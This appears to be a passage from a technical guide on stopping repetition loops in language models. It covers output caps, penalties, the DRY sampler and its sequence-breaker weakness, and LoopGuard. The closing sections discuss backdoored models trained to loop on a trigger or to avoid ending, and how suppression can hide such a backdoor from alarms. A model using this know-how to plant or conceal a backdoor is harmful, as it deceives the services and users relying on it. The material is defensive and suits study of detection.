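An output cap stops an endless answer whatever the cause, but only after the service has generated every token up to the cap. A lower cap wastes fewer tokens but cuts off more legitimate long answers. A service can reduce this trade-off by setting different caps for different tasks, such as a low one for titles and a high one for reports.

A penalty instead lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared, to help the model leave the loop and finish its answer. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows why this often fails under top-p sampling, a common method in which the software keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches p. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, only that token is kept, so the chance of escape is zero. Chen and Wang call such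 a loop locked.

They measured this on eleven open models by repeating sentences and other short texts up to 200 times. Between 71% and 100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, but none were when the software could choose from the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a penalty subtracts d from the loop token's raw score and leaves the alternatives alone. If the token's original probability is q, it stays locked as long as

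ln(q / (1 − q)) − d ≥ ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

For q = 0.99, the left-hand logarithm is about 4.6. A penalty of 2 reduces it to 2.6, which is still above 2.2, so the penalty is too small to free the token. A penalty of 3 would be enough, but only until further repetition raised q above 0.9945.

A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however many times a token has appeared, so a strong enough loop can continue despite it. A frequency penalty grows with each appearance and should eventually break the loop if the software counts over a long enough stretch of text. The popular program llama.cpp counts over only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits this penalty too.

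### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. If the last M tokens match an earlier passage and the candidate is the token that followed that passage, its score falls by

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

with llama.cpp's default settings, for any M of at least 2. A match of three tokens costs 1.4 and a match of ten costs about 70. The strongest preference for a loop that Chen and Wang measured was about 38 on the same scale, so a long enough match should always break the loop.

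Philipp Weidmann introduced DRY in 2024, and several programs for running open models adopted it before anyone had properly compared it with the alternatives. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, August 2026) made that comparison, measuring how often three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens.

| Control | Share of steps that extended an earlier sequence |
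|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 4.3% |

DRY reduced this kind of repetition by 47%. The outright ban reduced it more, but it also blocks necessary repetition, and it lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores by at least ten points on two standard benchmarks. The model's scores stayed about the same with DRY.

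To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at certain characters, called sequence breakers, which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. In October 2026 Chen and Wang reported that these breakers limit the penalty on loops that contain them. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, M cannot exceed g − 1, so the penalty is at most 4.3 when g is 6 and 13.1 when g is 8.

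With DRY switched on, 61% of locked texts with g = 6 stayed locked, compared with 0.2% of those with g = 8. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that survived DRY had a g of 7 or less. Such loops are common in structured text, such as short lines that each pair a label with a value. A planted loop of short lines would also be more likely to survive DRY.

Chen and Wang propose an extra penalty that ignores breakers and grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. Adding it to DRY cut the number of loops in 1,800 structured answers from 167 to 34, and the number of answers that reached the length limit from 150 to zero.

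They also found that DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, a drop the August comparison had not found. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters, while Weidmann and colleagues checked mathematics on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so model size may explain the disagreement. Replacing DRY's own penalty with the new one kept the original accuracy and left only one of the 1,800 answers at the limit, but the models' lists then contained fewer new items.

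### LoopGuard

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) intervenes in the model's working memory instead of its token scores. This memory is a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which the model would otherwise have to recompute for every new token. During a loop, the cache fills with near-identical entries. Some services save memory by keeping only the entries that receive the most attention. During a loop, these are the repetitive ones, so discarding the rest can make the loop worse.

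LoopGuard monitors the variety of recent tokens, how well they compress, and how long the model has given almost all the probability to one token at each step. When enough of these signals indicate a loop, and the text has also stopped changing or its ending has begun to repeat, LoopGuard removes the repeated passage from the cache. It keeps the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of the earlier text and some recent text from outside the loop. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

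On a benchmark of prompts designed to cause loops, LoopGuard reduced the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points. The experiments used greedy decoding, which encourages loops, and counted an answer as a loop only if its length came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token cap. The reduction would probably be much smaller on ordinary prompts, where fewer answers loop. LoopGuard also requires control of the software that runs the model, so customers who only send prompts to someone else's model can't use it.

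### Suppression leaves the trigger in place

Caps, penalties and LoopGuard all leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the next prompt with the trigger sets off the same behaviour. None of them fixes a near-empty answer, and only a cap limits random text. Breaking a loop also does not guarantee a useful answer. A model that an attacker has trained to avoid the end-of-text token may write something else until it reaches the cap.

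Suppressing repetition can hide a backdoor. If DRY breaks a planted loop after it has run twice, the answer may look merely clumsy and never set off an alarm. A service that uses such methods should therefore record each strong intervention with its prompt, and include these records when it groups alarms by phrase.

Once the service has found the trigger phrase, it can block prompts that contain it, although variants may still get through. To remove the backdoor, the service has to retrain the model or replace it with a version from before the poisoning. If the model's parameters are public, everyone who has downloaded them has to do the same.
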